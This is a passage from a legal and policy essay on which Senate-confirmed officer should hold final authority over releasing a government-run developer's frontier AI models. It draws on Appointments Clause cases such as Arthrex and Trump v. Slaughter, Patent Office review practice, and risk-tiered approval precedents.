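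Congress can also require appointees to have some expertise. After Hurricane Katrina, it required the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to have emergency management experience and at least five years of executive leadership. President George W. Bush objected that this ruled out too many good candidates, but the requirement is still law. A takeover statute could require experience in testing AI systems or running hazardous operations. The more detailed the requirement, though, the more likely a President is to call it an intrusion on the power to nominate.

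The main drawback of Senate confirmation is delay. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that tracks appointments, found that President Biden's nominees waited more than six months on average for confirmation, while Reagan's waited less than three. New and controversial agencies can wait much longer. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. A frontier developer may finish one model and start training its successor within six months.

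The Senate has since sped up its last step. In September 2025 its Republican majority changed the chamber's practice to let senators confirm many nominees below Cabinet rank with a single vote. They approved 48 that month, 107 in October and 97 in December. By the end of the year the Senate had confirmed more than 400 of President Trump's civilian nominees, more than it confirmed in Biden's first year. The change doesn't cover judges or Cabinet secretaries, and it doesn't shorten the background checks and committee hearings that come first or help a nominee whom the majority opposes. Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford note in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and they could keep the practice, drop it or leave a nominee in committee.

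Group voting also weakens the reason for choosing a confirmed Administrator. If the Senate approves the Administrator in the same vote as a hundred ambassadors and assistant secretaries, few senators will have thought for long about the person who will release frontier models. Congress could use the takeover statute to require a separate vote, but the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules, so a later Senate could abandon the requirement.

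Someone must also hold the power while the office is empty. The Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 lets certain officials serve temporarily when a confirmed officer dies, resigns or cannot work. It is poorly suited to a new office, which nobody has left. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, it let the Treasury Secretary exercise some of the new powers until the Senate confirmed a director. An AI statute should likewise name a confirmed officer to act in the interim and specify whether that officer may approve releases or only stop them.

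When the Supreme Court sent *Arthrex* back for the Director to consider, the office was vacant. The Commissioner for Patents, whom the Secretary of Commerce had appointed without a Senate vote, was performing the Director's duties and refused to rehear the case. The Federal Circuit upheld the refusal in 2022, so the company never got the decision by a confirmed officer that it had won the right to. The court relied on *United States v. Eaton* (1898), which allows a subordinate to do a principal officer's work for a limited time under special conditions. Under that exception, a short vacancy at the AI agency would probably not invalidate its approvals. A government that left the office empty for years to avoid a Senate fight would have a much weaker claim to the exception.

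### What Trump v. Slaughter changes

At some agencies, Senate-confirmed officers used to be protected from dismissal without cause. The five members of the Federal Trade Commission served seven-year terms, and by statute the President could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic commissioner without alleging any of these grounds. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the protection was unconstitutional. It also overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which had upheld the same protection.

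Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so officers who exercise it are using the President's power. A President who could not dismiss them would be responsible for decisions that other people controlled. The Senate may refuse to confirm a President's nominees, but Congress may not force the President to keep officers he cannot work with.

This applies to the Administrator only if running an AI developer is an exercise of executive power. The commission made binding rules, judged cases and sued companies for penalties. An agency that trains models and offers them to customers might do none of those things. Roberts also acknowledged that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and mentioned the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University, which both have congressional charters.

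But the Administrator is much more like Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, whom President Wilson dismissed, than like the president of Georgetown. Myers ran a public service with government staff and money. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court held that the President could dismiss him without the Senate's agreement, and even Slaughter's lawyer accepted that postmasters must be removable at will. An Administrator who commits the United States to releasing a powerful model would find it hard to claim more protection from removal than a postmaster.

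The Federal Reserve is the known exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five to four, the Court kept a Federal Reserve governor in office while her lawsuit continued. As the law firm Paul Weiss explains, the Court relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had shielded from presidential control because they feared political manipulation of money. The exception rests on that particular history, and AI developers have no early counterpart, though supporters of an independent AI agency might say, perhaps rightly, that political manipulation of frontier models is just as frightening.

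Senate confirmation lets senators scrutinize an Administrator before she is appointed, but it does not make her independent afterwards. Even if she sincerely tells the Senate that she will never publish dangerous weights, the President can dismiss her the first time she refuses to do so. Senators should therefore ask nominees what they would do under pressure, but should not treat the answers as a safeguard.

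A fixed term can still give the Senate some influence over an officer whom the President can remove. Roberts discusses James Madison's proposal that the Comptroller of the Treasury serve for a set number of years unless the President removed him sooner. The Comptroller would then depend on the President to keep the job and on the Senate to be reappointed. Similarly, an Administrator seeking another three-year term would have to defend a record of approvals before the Senate, though the President could still dismiss the Administrator before the term ended.

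Roberts says almost nothing in the opinion about inferior officers such as the release director. He mentions them only in passing, when he recalls that the Court in *Morrison* refused to decide removal questions by rigid categories, "at least for inferior officers". Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, pointed out that *United States v. Perkins* (1886) allows Congress to protect inferior officers whom a department head appoints. But she doubted that the majority's reasoning could be limited to principal officers, since inferior officers also exercise executive power. The government had conceded at oral argument that its argument also applied to them.

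The Congressional Research Service sees two open questions: whether Congress may still limit the dismissal of such officers, and whether the President may dismiss them directly when a department head appointed them. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's language about the President's subordinates was "extraordinarily broad". For the release director in the hospital's case, the second question matters little in practice, because a President can tell the secretary to dismiss the director and can replace a secretary who refuses. The first question matters more if Congress wants to protect the director from dismissal, and Congress should expect a challenge to that protection.

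### The secretary of an existing department

The secretary could hold the final word instead, with the Administrator as another layer below. This design is sound for the same reason as the first, and it avoids a dispute about rank because a Cabinet secretary is clearly a principal officer. It may also be quicker to set up, since the department already has a secretary.

The Department of Energy offers a precedent for this arrangement. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which handles the department's nuclear weapons work, has its own Senate-confirmed head. The Secretary of Energy can direct the agency through that head, but other department officials cannot give its staff orders. An AI agency with the same protection would answer to two confirmed officers, its own head and the department's secretary, but not to the department's budget office or press office.

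The drawback is that a secretary who also manages national laboratories or trade disputes will have little time to read about a model's behavior in tests, and will often sign what the Administrator recommends. That is probably lawful, as it was for the Administrator who signed sixty recommendations in a row, but the person with the most legal authority may understand the decision least. The Senate will also have confirmed the present secretary before the department had any frontier models, when no senator had reason to ask about them.

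Congress could let the Administrator give routine approvals and reserve only the decision to publish weights for the secretary. The secretary would decide a few times a year, on the one question where a mistake can't be undone. The statute should still let the secretary reverse the Administrator's other decisions. Otherwise, two officials in the department will each claim final authority over a different stage of the same model's life cycle.

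### A confirmed board

A board of five Senate-confirmed members can hold final approval authority as securely as a single Senate-confirmed Administrator. If the agency is freestanding, the board can also appoint the release director.

Congress has usually chosen boards because they offer independence and political balance. *Slaughter* removed much of that independence and left the balance in doubt, because a President can dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty. According to Sotomayor, the Federal Trade Commission had only two members left by the time of the decision. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, doubted that protected boards had ever been as expert as their founders hoped. William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, seems to have got his job mainly through loyalty to the Republican Party, after losing a race for the Senate.

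Deliberation remains, and Congress can still give the board rules that force some of it. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorums and supermajority votes, which would require a President's own appointees to win over at least one other member. These rules make action harder, which suits decisions to release a model but is dangerous for decisions to withdraw one. If three of five seats were empty and the statute required a quorum for every decision, the two remaining members could not lawfully shut down a model that was helping intruders break into hospitals.

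A government enterprise can lose the quorum its board needs to act. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that sells electricity to about ten million people, has a nine-member board confirmed by the Senate. President Trump dismissed members in the spring of 2025, and the board lacked a quorum for most of the rest of the year. The corporation's managers kept the power on but could not make some major decisions. An AI statute should let any single board member suspend a model until the board can meet.

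Boards also make it harder to tell who is responsible for a decision. Roberts quoted Hamilton's warning in *Federalist* No. 70 that having several people in charge tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility". A three-to-two vote on a five-member board at least leaves a record, but if the members approve a release by consensus after private discussion, the hospital and the voters have nobody in particular to blame.

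### A chief executive whom the board chooses

A government that took over an AI company might want to keep the company's chief executive by having a Senate-confirmed board hire that person, as a company's directors normally would. The board may do this if it heads a department and can dismiss the executive at will and reverse their decisions. The litigation over Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, shows how this plan can go wrong.

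Amtrak runs most of its trains on track that freight railroads own. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to jointly write standards for punctuality and service. A freight railroad that delayed passenger trains too often could face a federal investigation and have to pay damages. The freight railroads' trade association sued, arguing that Congress could not give a private company a share in regulating its own industry. In *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for this purpose and sent the case back.

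Justice Samuel Alito agreed but added in a separate opinion that if Amtrak is the government when it helps make rules, the Appointments Clause applies to the people who run it. Amtrak then had nine directors: the Secretary of Transportation, seven others whom the Senate had confirmed, and Amtrak's own president, whom the other eight had chosen. The government called Amtrak's president an inferior officer. Alito doubted this because the president had an equal vote on the board. If the eight confirmed directors split four to four, Amtrak's president would cast the deciding vote without ever having been confirmed by the Senate.

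The Postal Service's confirmed governors similarly choose the Postmaster General, who then joins them on the board. A federal appeals court upheld that arrangement in *Silver v. United States Postal Service* (1991), largely because the governors could dismiss the Postmaster General whenever they liked. Alito wrote only for himself, so *Silver* may be the better guide to how a court would rule. But a drafter can avoid choosing between the two opinions by letting the chief executive attend the AI board's meetings without a vote.

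Alito also objected to how deadlocks would be resolved. If Amtrak and the Railroad Administration could not agree on standards, either could ask another agency, the Surface Transportation Board, to appoint an arbitrator whose decision would bind them both. Alito thought a private arbitrator could not hold such power at all, and a government arbitrator would be making final rules with no superior to check them. Inferior officers could do many things, he wrote, but "nothing final should appear in the Federal Register" until a presidential appointee had at least signed off on it.

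In 2016 the D.C. Circuit agreed about the arbitrator. It held that the arbitrator was a principal officer because nobody could review the arbitrator's decision, so only the President could make the appointment, with the Senate's consent. The court did not settle the dispute about Amtrak's president. Nobody had ever appointed an arbitrator, since Amtrak and the Railroad Administration had reached agreement in 2010, but the statute was defective because of the power it would have given one. Two years later the same court cut the arbitration clause out of the law and let the rest stand, because without the clause the Railroad Administration could refuse any standard it disliked.

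An AI developer would be tempted to use a similar arbitrator. Its safety and product staff will disagree about releases, and a panel of outside scientists might seem the fairest way to settle those disputes. The panel's members must be appointed in the same way as the board's if their decisions bind the board, but they can be ordinary advisers if the board may reject them.

In its 2016 decision, the court also found a due process violation because Amtrak was helping to regulate freight railroads while competing with them for use of the track. A government-run AI developer that helped write binding safety rules for its private competitors would invite the same objection, even if Congress set up its appointments properly.

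### The President in person

The Appointments Clause does not prevent the President from signing each approval, since the President is elected. Congress already uses this design for foreign takeovers of American companies. A committee of officials studies each deal that may threaten national security, but only the President can prohibit one. The President must decide within 15 days after the committee finishes its investigation.

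That system suits a handful of cases a year. If it applied to every decision in a model's life, the President would have too many checkpoints and software updates to review and would want to delegate. A general delegation statute, section 301 of title 3, allows the President to delegate such functions only to heads of departments or agencies and to officials whose posts require Senate confirmation. Even if a law names the President as the approving official, the decision may therefore soon return to the secretary or the Administrator, unless Congress forbids delegation altogether.

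Presidential decisions can also change abruptly. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025, and President Trump allowed it, with conditions, in June. If a model stays on government computers, voters might welcome the chance to reverse a decision about it at an election, but a new president cannot take back weights that have already been published.

If the President signed the approval, the hospital would lose its appointments claim and probably also the ordinary argument that someone had ignored the test results. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people challenge agency decisions as unreasonable or poorly explained, but the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the Act does not cover the President. The hospital could still raise other constitutional claims.

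A President may also want to make a decision that the statute gives to the Administrator, and lawyers have argued for two centuries about whether that is allowed. In 1823 Attorney General William Wirt advised President Monroe that he could not take over decisions that Congress had given to the Treasury's accounting officers, though he could make sure that they did their jobs. *Slaughter* strengthens the case for presidential control by referring to the President's "superintendence", but it decided only that the President has the power to dismiss. If Wirt was right, the President must find an Administrator who is willing to sign.

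That may be a real obstacle. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the Attorney General to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The Attorney General resigned instead, and his deputy also refused and left. The third official in line carried out the order that evening, but the political backlash forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor within weeks. Leaving the decision with the Administrator gives the public a similar chance to notice a struggle over a dangerous release.

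### A White House adviser who answers only to the President

A President might prefer to leave decisions about models to a trusted White House assistant. The assistant may lawfully advise on those decisions. The national security adviser has never needed Senate confirmation, and federal law lets the President hire White House staff freely.

Giving the final word to a presidential adviser is the weakest of these designs. An adviser with standing legal power to approve releases would almost certainly be an officer of the United States. One who answers only to the President lacks the Senate-confirmed superior that *Edmond* requires of an inferior officer, and so appears to be a principal officer appointed without the Senate's consent. The government might reply that the Appointments Clause lets Congress give the appointment of inferior officers to "the President alone", but that phrase concerns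 who may appoint them and does not show that they can lack a confirmed supervisor. Congress would also have to create the office by statute.

The adviser could avoid this objection by only making recommendations, which the Administrator would be free to reject. The dispute would then be over whether that freedom was real, as it was in the lawsuits over Elon Musk's role in the second Trump administration.

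The director of the Office of Management and Budget, who prepares the President's budget, served without Senate confirmation until the 1970s. In 1973 Congress passed a bill that would have required the sitting director to be confirmed, but Nixon vetoed it. A 1974 law required confirmation only for future directors, who have gone through it since and remained close to the President. If Congress wants someone close to the President to approve models, it could likewise create a post that requires Senate confirmation.

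### Someone the Senate has already confirmed

Giving the job to an official the Senate has already confirmed would be faster. The leading case is *Shoemaker v. United States* (1893). In 1890 Congress set up a commission to buy land for Rock Creek Park in Washington and made two existing officers members by law: the Army's Chief of Engineers and the engineer who served as one of the District of Columbia's commissioners. A landowner named Shoemaker objected that Congress had in effect appointed them itself. The Supreme Court held that Congress may add duties to an existing office without a new appointment, and observed that these duties were "germane" (closely related) to the ones the two engineers already had.

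Without this rule, Congress could attach any duty to any office. It could then choose who runs the AI agency by giving that power to whichever confirmed official it liked best, even though the President had nominated that person for a different job.

*Weiss v. United States* (1994) loosened the rule for some cases. Two Marines who had pleaded guilty at courts-martial argued that their military judges, who were already commissioned officers appointed by the President with the Senate's consent, needed a second appointment as judges. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that they did not, because Congress had not picked out particular people. Senior military lawyers could assign the work to any of a large number of qualified officers. He thought the judges' duties were germane to their existing offices in any case, because all officers have some part in military discipline. Justice Scalia would have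 required the new duties to be germane in every such case.

Justice Souter agreed with the result in *Weiss* because he thought military judges were inferior officers. If the new duties amounted to a principal office, he argued, the government could not fill it by reassigning someone whom the Senate had confirmed to an inferior one. On that reasoning, Senate confirmation as a colonel would not be enough to let the government assign an officer to a principal office.

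A general would face the same difficulty if the AI post carried unreviewable power over releases. Senators also give military promotions little scrutiny, because they normally approve long lists of officers at once. Even so, one senator, Tommy Tuberville, held up more than 400 promotions for most of 2023 in a dispute over abortion policy. Unless Congress makes an exception, another statute bars most active-duty officers from civilian posts that require Senate confirmation. It would be easier to justify having a general review a model's military uses, under a secretary who could overrule the general, than having one decide what the public may download.

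The Secretary of Energy is a more natural choice. The department already runs supercomputers and keeps dangerous technology secure, so model approvals would probably count as germane. The Secretary of Agriculture would be hard to justify. Officials such as the director of national intelligence fall in between, since the director knows about foreign cyberattacks but has no obvious role in deciding whether a model is safe for schoolchildren.

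President Trump has already given that director a role in AI policy. On October 4, 2026, he announced a White House "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). By December the force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors before the end of the year, according to Hashim and colleagues.

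A task force like this can coordinate policy, but a presidential announcement can't give officers new statutory duties, as Congress did in *Shoemaker*. Legal authority to approve a government developer's models would have to come from a statute, or from a power that the President already held and could delegate. If Congress did give the task force that authority, it should also name one member to sign the approvals. Two heads from departments with different concerns would recreate the problem of deadlock that Amtrak's arbitrator was meant to resolve.

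### Who would sign under the bills in Congress

Three proposals now before Congress would regulate private developers of frontier models, and Hashim and colleagues report that each would let the government block dangerous models. None would create a government-run developer, but the drafters still had to choose who decides. Each proposal would put a new regulator in the Department of Commerce.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, makes the safest choice. Government evaluators would test models inside the companies before internal or external deployment, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary is a confirmed principal officer, so a company whose release was blocked would have no serious argument under the Appointments Clause. The draft would also let the Center for AI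 Standards and Innovation, an office within the department, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. That power may matter more than blocking one release, and the Secretary should be able to reverse the center's decisions to use it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license before any advanced model could be released. Independent verification organizations would do the testing instead of government staff. This is safe as long as a properly appointed official can read an organization's report and disagree with it. If a passing grade automatically produced a license, the private testers would have the kind of power that Alito thought no private arbitrator could hold.

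Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act since the summer, but the July version shows how easily the signing office can be overlooked. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary, who would make the Act's rules, receive reports of safety incidents, and license and oversee the verification organizations. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the President appoints every other Under Secretary of Commerce with the Senate's consent. An earlier draft had given much of the same work to the director of a center, whom the Secretary would also have appointed. The essay attributes the difference to a change in the office's title, from director to Under Secretary, without a change in the method of appointment.

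A title does not make anyone a principal officer, and the July version at least specifies who makes the appointment. The Secretary could presumably dismiss the Under Secretary at will, but the bill gives the power to make rules directly to the Under Secretary. Unless the Secretary could also reverse those rules, the Under Secretary would be an official whom a superior can fire but not overrule, a category whose status is unsettled, and would sign federal regulations without the Senate ever having considered the appointment. A company facing those rules would have a stronger case than the hospital, because the government could not answer that it was only managing its own models.

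## Writing the power of review into the statute

Whichever officer Congress gives the final decision, the statute must also set out how that officer reviews the release director's approvals. The one-sentence fix suggested under *Arthrex*, which lets the Administrator affirm, change or reverse any approval, would probably be enough to make the release director an inferior officer. But it doesn't specify how the Administrator learns of an approval, whether staff can release the model before she has read the file, or what happens if she never responds.

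The essential terms belong in the statute, because an agency head could change them quickly if Congress left those questions to the agency. The Patent Office answered the same questions itself after *Arthrex*, at first on web pages and later in a regulation, which it explained in *Rules Governing Director Review of Patent Trial and Appeal Board Decisions* (2024). In June 2026, the USPTO announced that its Director had used a ruling in a single case to waive one 14-day deadline and allow 30 days instead. That gave patent litigants more time and did them little harm. But if an AI agency could shorten a hold period as easily, a court would have less reason to trust the Administrator's supervision.

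### Who may call up an approval

At the Patent Office, only a party to the case may ask the Director to review a ruling, but the Director may also call one up for review without a request. An internal team reads the judges' rulings after they come out and flags some for the Director's attention, and an advisory committee of at least 11 officials makes recommendations. By August 2024, the Director had granted 24 requests and opened reviews in 36 other cases on the office's own initiative, according to the USPTO.

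An AI agency would depend even more on its own staff. A company that loses a patent will complain at once, but when the release director approves a model, nobody has lost anything yet, and a hospital that the model later harms doesn't know it has a reason to object. The statute should therefore require the release director to send every approval to the Administrator on the day of signing, together with the test results. It could also let named employees, such as the head of security testing, refer an approval to the Administrator, who would be free to ignore the referral.

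If a board has final approval, Congress must decide how many members it takes to call up a decision for review. The Securities and Exchange Commission's statute, 15 U.S.C. § 78d-1, is one model. It lets the Commission delegate many decisions to staff, but one commissioner's vote is enough to bring a decision before the full Commission. Under this rule, a majority can't keep a controversial approval off the agenda. But it would also let one member of an AI board call up every decision, so the statute should limit how long a review can last.

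### How freely the Administrator may decide

Review can be optional, as the Supreme Court explained in *Arthrex* and repeated in *Braidwood*, so "may review" is enough. "Shall review" would be a mistake for small decisions because it would use up the Administrator's time. But the discretion must belong to the Administrator. If she could open a review only after a safety committee had found an error, the committee would control whether the release director had a superior.

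Patent lawyers disagreed about how closely the Director should follow the judges' findings. Four commenters on the 2024 rule asked for a fixed standard. One wanted the Director to accept the judges' view of the facts unless it was clearly wrong, and another wanted the Director to decide everything afresh. The USPTO adopted neither, reasoning that *Arthrex* required the Director to have the power to review decisions but did not prescribe how to use it.

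For models, Congress should write the second approach into the statute, because most disputes will be about how dangerous a model is. The Administrator should also be free to consider new evidence. The Patent Office normally bars new evidence from requests for review, which is fair when both sides have already had a chance to present their case. But if a security test finishes the day after the release director signs the approval, its result may be the best reason to reverse it.

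Braidwood Management objected that the Secretary could not force the Task Force to give a service a high grade. The majority replied that the Court's precedents had never required a superior to be able to compel a subordinate to act. So the Administrator's power to reverse approvals is essential, while a power to overturn refusals is a matter of policy, though an Administrator will probably want both.

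Wide discretion lets an official consider matters unrelated to the question under review. In March 2026 the Patent Office's Director, John Squires, announced that he would consider how far the products involved were made and sold in the United States when choosing which patent challenges to hear, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026). Whatever the merits of that policy, it has nothing to do with whether a patent is valid. An Administrator with similar freedom could block a safe release to please a favored competitor. Congress can address this by listing a few things she may not consider, such as a customer's political donations, while leaving her judgment of the danger unrestricted. A list of the only permitted reasons for a reversal would be riskier, because it might limit her to checking paperwork again.

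### Whether the approval waits

A request for review at the Patent Office does not pause the case unless the Director orders a pause. The office can let the case continue because it can undo most of its decisions later. The USPTO's *Status of Director Review requests* lists a dispute between TikTok and CellSpin in which the acting Director opened a review in June 2025. In March 2026, almost ten months later, Director Squires cancelled the decision to hear the challenge.

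Late reversals still harm the people involved. In *Squires Institution Flips Are Increasing Uncertainty at PTAB* (2026), the patent lawyer Josh Nightingale explained that parties used to assume a final ruling would follow once the office had agreed to hear a case, and that Squires's reversals had challenged or perhaps destroyed that assumption. A customer who built a product on an AI model would have the same complaint if the Administrator withdrew the model months after its release, and the withdrawal would accomplish nothing if the weights had already been published.

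A hold period avoids both problems. If an approval takes effect ten days after the Administrator receives it, the statute should make clear that she has those ten days to decide whether to open a review and can finish it later. After the Patent Office began accepting requests about which cases to hear, in July 2023, the Director took nearly two months on average merely to grant or deny one. When the Director delegated reviews to panels of senior judges, the panels often took about 30 days. One review in May 2026 took only eight days from opening to decision, but few AI agencies could count on that speed for a difficult file.

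Calling up an approval should therefore stop the clock. Otherwise, an Administrator who found something alarming on the ninth day would have only one day to resolve it. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's roughly similar rules, a staff decision normally takes effect at once, but a single commissioner's call for review generally puts it on hold until the Commission orders otherwise.

Some decisions should not wait for review. If the release director discovers that customers are using a model to attack hospitals, the director must be able to withdraw it immediately, and the Administrator can decide afterwards whether to restore it. Repairing a broken safeguard is equally urgent. The Administrator should also be able to end a hold period early by signing the approval herself. This raises no appointments problem, because a confirmed officer has made the decision.

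### What silence means

An Administrator will let many hold periods expire without acting. The statute must specify whether the model may then go ahead, and existing law has examples of both rules.

Confirmed officers at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Patent Office are answerable for the decisions they let stand. If the Commission declines to review a staff decision, or if nobody seeks review in time, the statute deems the decision "the action of the Commission". At the Patent Office, a ruling by the office's judges becomes its final decision unless a party asks for rehearing or review or the Director opens a review. The Director must normally do so within 21 days after the parties' deadline.

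Under 45 CFR 147.130, which the Supreme Court cited in *Braidwood*, the recommendations of the government's vaccine committee are not "in effect" until the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adopts them, so the director can block a recommendation by doing nothing.

Either rule can keep the subordinate an inferior officer, because under both a superior can stop the decision in time. But if silence counts as approval, an overworked Administrator may let a dangerous model be released, while treating silence as refusal may leave a useful model unused for weeks even though no one has found fault with it.

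The better rule depends on whether anyone can undo the decision. An Administrator who misses a problem in a model offered as a service can shut the service down the next day, so the statute can reasonably treat her silence as approval. She cannot recall published weights, so publishing them should require her signature. The statute should also pause the review period whenever nobody can lawfully exercise the Administrator's powers. Otherwise the release director could sign an approval during a vacancy, wait ten days and release the model with no superior able to object.

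### What the agency must write down

When the Patent Office's Director grants a review and doesn't withdraw the grant, the review must end in a public decision that gives reasons. A refusal needs no reasons and appears only in a spreadsheet that the office updates monthly. This arrangement is sensible because the office had denied 337 requests by August 2024, and writing a reasoned opinion for each would have taken time away from the cases that deserved one.

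The practice became less informative in October 2025, when Squires took over the initial decision on whether to hear each patent challenge. Morrison Foerster's *The Director Decides* reported that he would usually give only "summary notice" of the result. *USPTO Director Squires Will Personally Make All IPR and PGR Institution Decisions*, from another law firm, Lippes Mathias, describes this as a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

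If the Administrator approved a frontier model without giving reasons, Congress would have nothing to examine and the hospital would have little to challenge. She should have to give written reasons whenever she reverses the release director or approves the publication of weights. She could not always publish those reasons in full, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into hospital networks would help intruders. The statute could require a complete version for the relevant committees of Congress and a shorter one for the public.

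The agency should also log when each file reached the Administrator, whether she called it up for review, and who advised her. If the hospital argues that the release director had no real superior, the government could then use the log, rather than people's memories, to show that the Administrator had the test results for ten days before the release.

### Delegation and empty offices

Under the USPTO's *Delegated Rehearing Panel*, the Director may delegate reviews to three judges who did not hear the original case, drawn from the chief judge and the chief judge's deputies. The parties may not ask the Director to review the panel's decision, but the Director may still review it without a request. This keeps the arrangement consistent with *Arthrex*, because a Senate-confirmed officer can still reverse the panel.

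Directors have used this power differently. Katherine Vidal, who held the post from 2022 to 2024, delegated two reviews and decided more than 60 cases herself. Coke Morgan Stewart, the acting Director in early 2025, delegated four in less than four months and generally gave the panels 30 days, according to McGuireWoods' *Role of USPTO's Delegated Rehearing Panel Changing With New Administration* (2025). One commenter on the 2024 rule wanted the Director to delegate nearly everything, arguing that a political appointee's involvement in private disputes makes people distrust the patent system. The office preferred to leave the choice to each Director.

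Congress may not want to give the Administrator that choice for every model. Courts generally presume that an officer may delegate a power unless the statute shows otherwise, so if the clause does not mention delegation, she could probably let a deputy the Senate never confirmed decide whether to publish weights. She could reverse the deputy's decision only before publication. The statute should let her delegate the review of minor decisions but forbid her to delegate the review of decisions to publish weights.

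That choice also affects what happens when her office is empty. In *Arthrex, Inc. v. Smith & Nephew, Inc.* (2022), for example, the Federal Circuit let the Commissioner for Patents use the absent Director's power of review. The court noted that he had been standing in for 268 days, fewer than the 309 that the Supreme Court had accepted in *Eaton*. It also held that the Vacancies Reform Act did not restrict him, because the Act covers only duties that a statute or regulation reserves to one officer.

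If Congress reserves the publication of weights to the Administrator alone, the Act will apply to that decision. An approval signed by someone whom the Act does not authorize would then have no legal force, and nobody could ratify it later. This protects against an unauthorized stand-in publishing weights during a long vacancy. It could also leave the agency unable to publish any weights for months, which Congress may find acceptable.

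### Five years of review at the Patent Office

Senior officers have struggled with technical approvals since the first years of the republic. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Arthrex*, Chief Justice Roberts recalled the Patent Board of 1790, on which the Secretary of State, the Secretary of War and the Attorney General decided which inventions deserved patents. Thomas Jefferson, then Secretary of State, did most of the work while also running American diplomacy. He later admitted having to give "uninformed opinions" on rights that were often valuable. The board demanded too much of its three busy members. Congress abolished it in 1793, and for the next four decades the government granted patents without examining whether the inventions were new.

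The modern Director's power of review has been easier to manage, largely because the Director denies most requests. Parties made 132 requests in the first five months after *Arthrex*. By the end of November 2021, the office had denied 75, granted one in full and granted another in part, while 54 were still pending, according to Managing IP's *What does USPTO director review really change?* By August 2024, it had received 382 requests and resolved 369, granting 24, or about 6.5 percent. The rate rose somewhat under the new administration. Winston & Strawn's *USPTO Director Review Insights And PTAB Policy Shifts* (2025) counted seven grants and 53 denials in the first three months of 2025.

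These figures show that a confirmed officer can have final authority over the decisions of nearly 200 judges while rewriting only a small fraction of them, which should reassure a drafter who worries that one person can't supervise so many decisions. *Arthrex* requires nothing more. But the judges had already heard both sides and written an opinion in each case. The release director's files would need to be as good before the Administrator could safely leave most approvals alone.

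In October 2025 Squires, the head of the office, took over the initial decisions instead of only reviewing them, much like an Administrator who insists on approving every model herself. Lippes Mathias predicted a bottleneck. The law sets a deadline for deciding whether to hear a challenge, so a single Director doing the work of all those judges could keep up only by spending less time on each file.

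Between October 2025 and June 2026, the office made 681 decisions on whether to refuse a challenge for discretionary reasons and another 416 on the merits or other grounds, according to the USPTO's *Trial Stats June 2026* (2026). A Director who made all 1,097 decisions personally, working 50 hours a week on nothing else, would have had less than two hours for each. Squires had help from his staff, and some of the decisions may not have been his, but he also had an office of thousands of people to run.

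In September 2026 Squires told the Senate that the judges would soon resume deciding whether challenges had enough merit to be heard (Law360, *Squires Confirms PTAB Judges Will Resume Institution Calls*). They resumed on November 16, a little over a year after he had taken the work away from them (Quinn 2026, *Squires Returns Merits-Based Institution to PTAB Judges*). Overload may not have been his only reason for giving it back. The experiment is still a warning to any Administrator who plans to read everything, especially since a hurried review of a frontier model could do more damage than one of a patent.

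### Sorting approvals by risk

The alternative is to decide in advance which approvals deserve the Administrator's time. Two federal policies for other dangerous technologies show how to do this.

The first concerns spacecraft that carry nuclear material, such as the plutonium that powers some NASA probes. National Security Presidential Memorandum 20, which President Trump signed in August 2019, sorted government launches of these spacecraft into three tiers. The lowest tier covered radioactive material up to 100,000 times a reference quantity that international transport rules set for each substance. The middle tier covered larger amounts and reactors fueled with low-enriched uranium. It also covered launches with smaller amounts if the safety analysis found at least a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that would expose a member of the public to between 5 and 25 rem of radiation. (The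 average American receives about 0.6 rem a year.) The top tier covered reactors fueled with highly enriched uranium and any launch with at least a one-in-a-million chance of an exposure above 25 rem.

The head of the agency sponsoring the mission could approve a launch in the lower two tiers, though an interagency board had to review the safety analysis for the middle tier. Only the President could approve a launch in the top tier.

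This system used two kinds of threshold, and an AI statute could do the same. The first was the quantity of material, which was easy to measure before anyone had studied the mission closely, much as the computing power used in a training run is easy to measure before anyone has tested the model. The second was the estimated chance of harm, which could move a mission into a higher tier even if it carried little material. Likewise, a small model that proved very good at breaking into computers would go to the Administrator. Engineers have decades of data on rockets that explode, but nobody can yet estimate a one-in-a-million chance of disaster from a frontier model with any confidence, so an AI statute would have to use test scores in place of probabilities.

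The second policy, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, splits approval into two stages. The directive, reissued in January 2023, governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It required senior officials to approve many of these weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces could field them. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff took part both times, joined by the department's head of research at the first stage and its head of acquisition at the second. All four posts require Senate confirmation.

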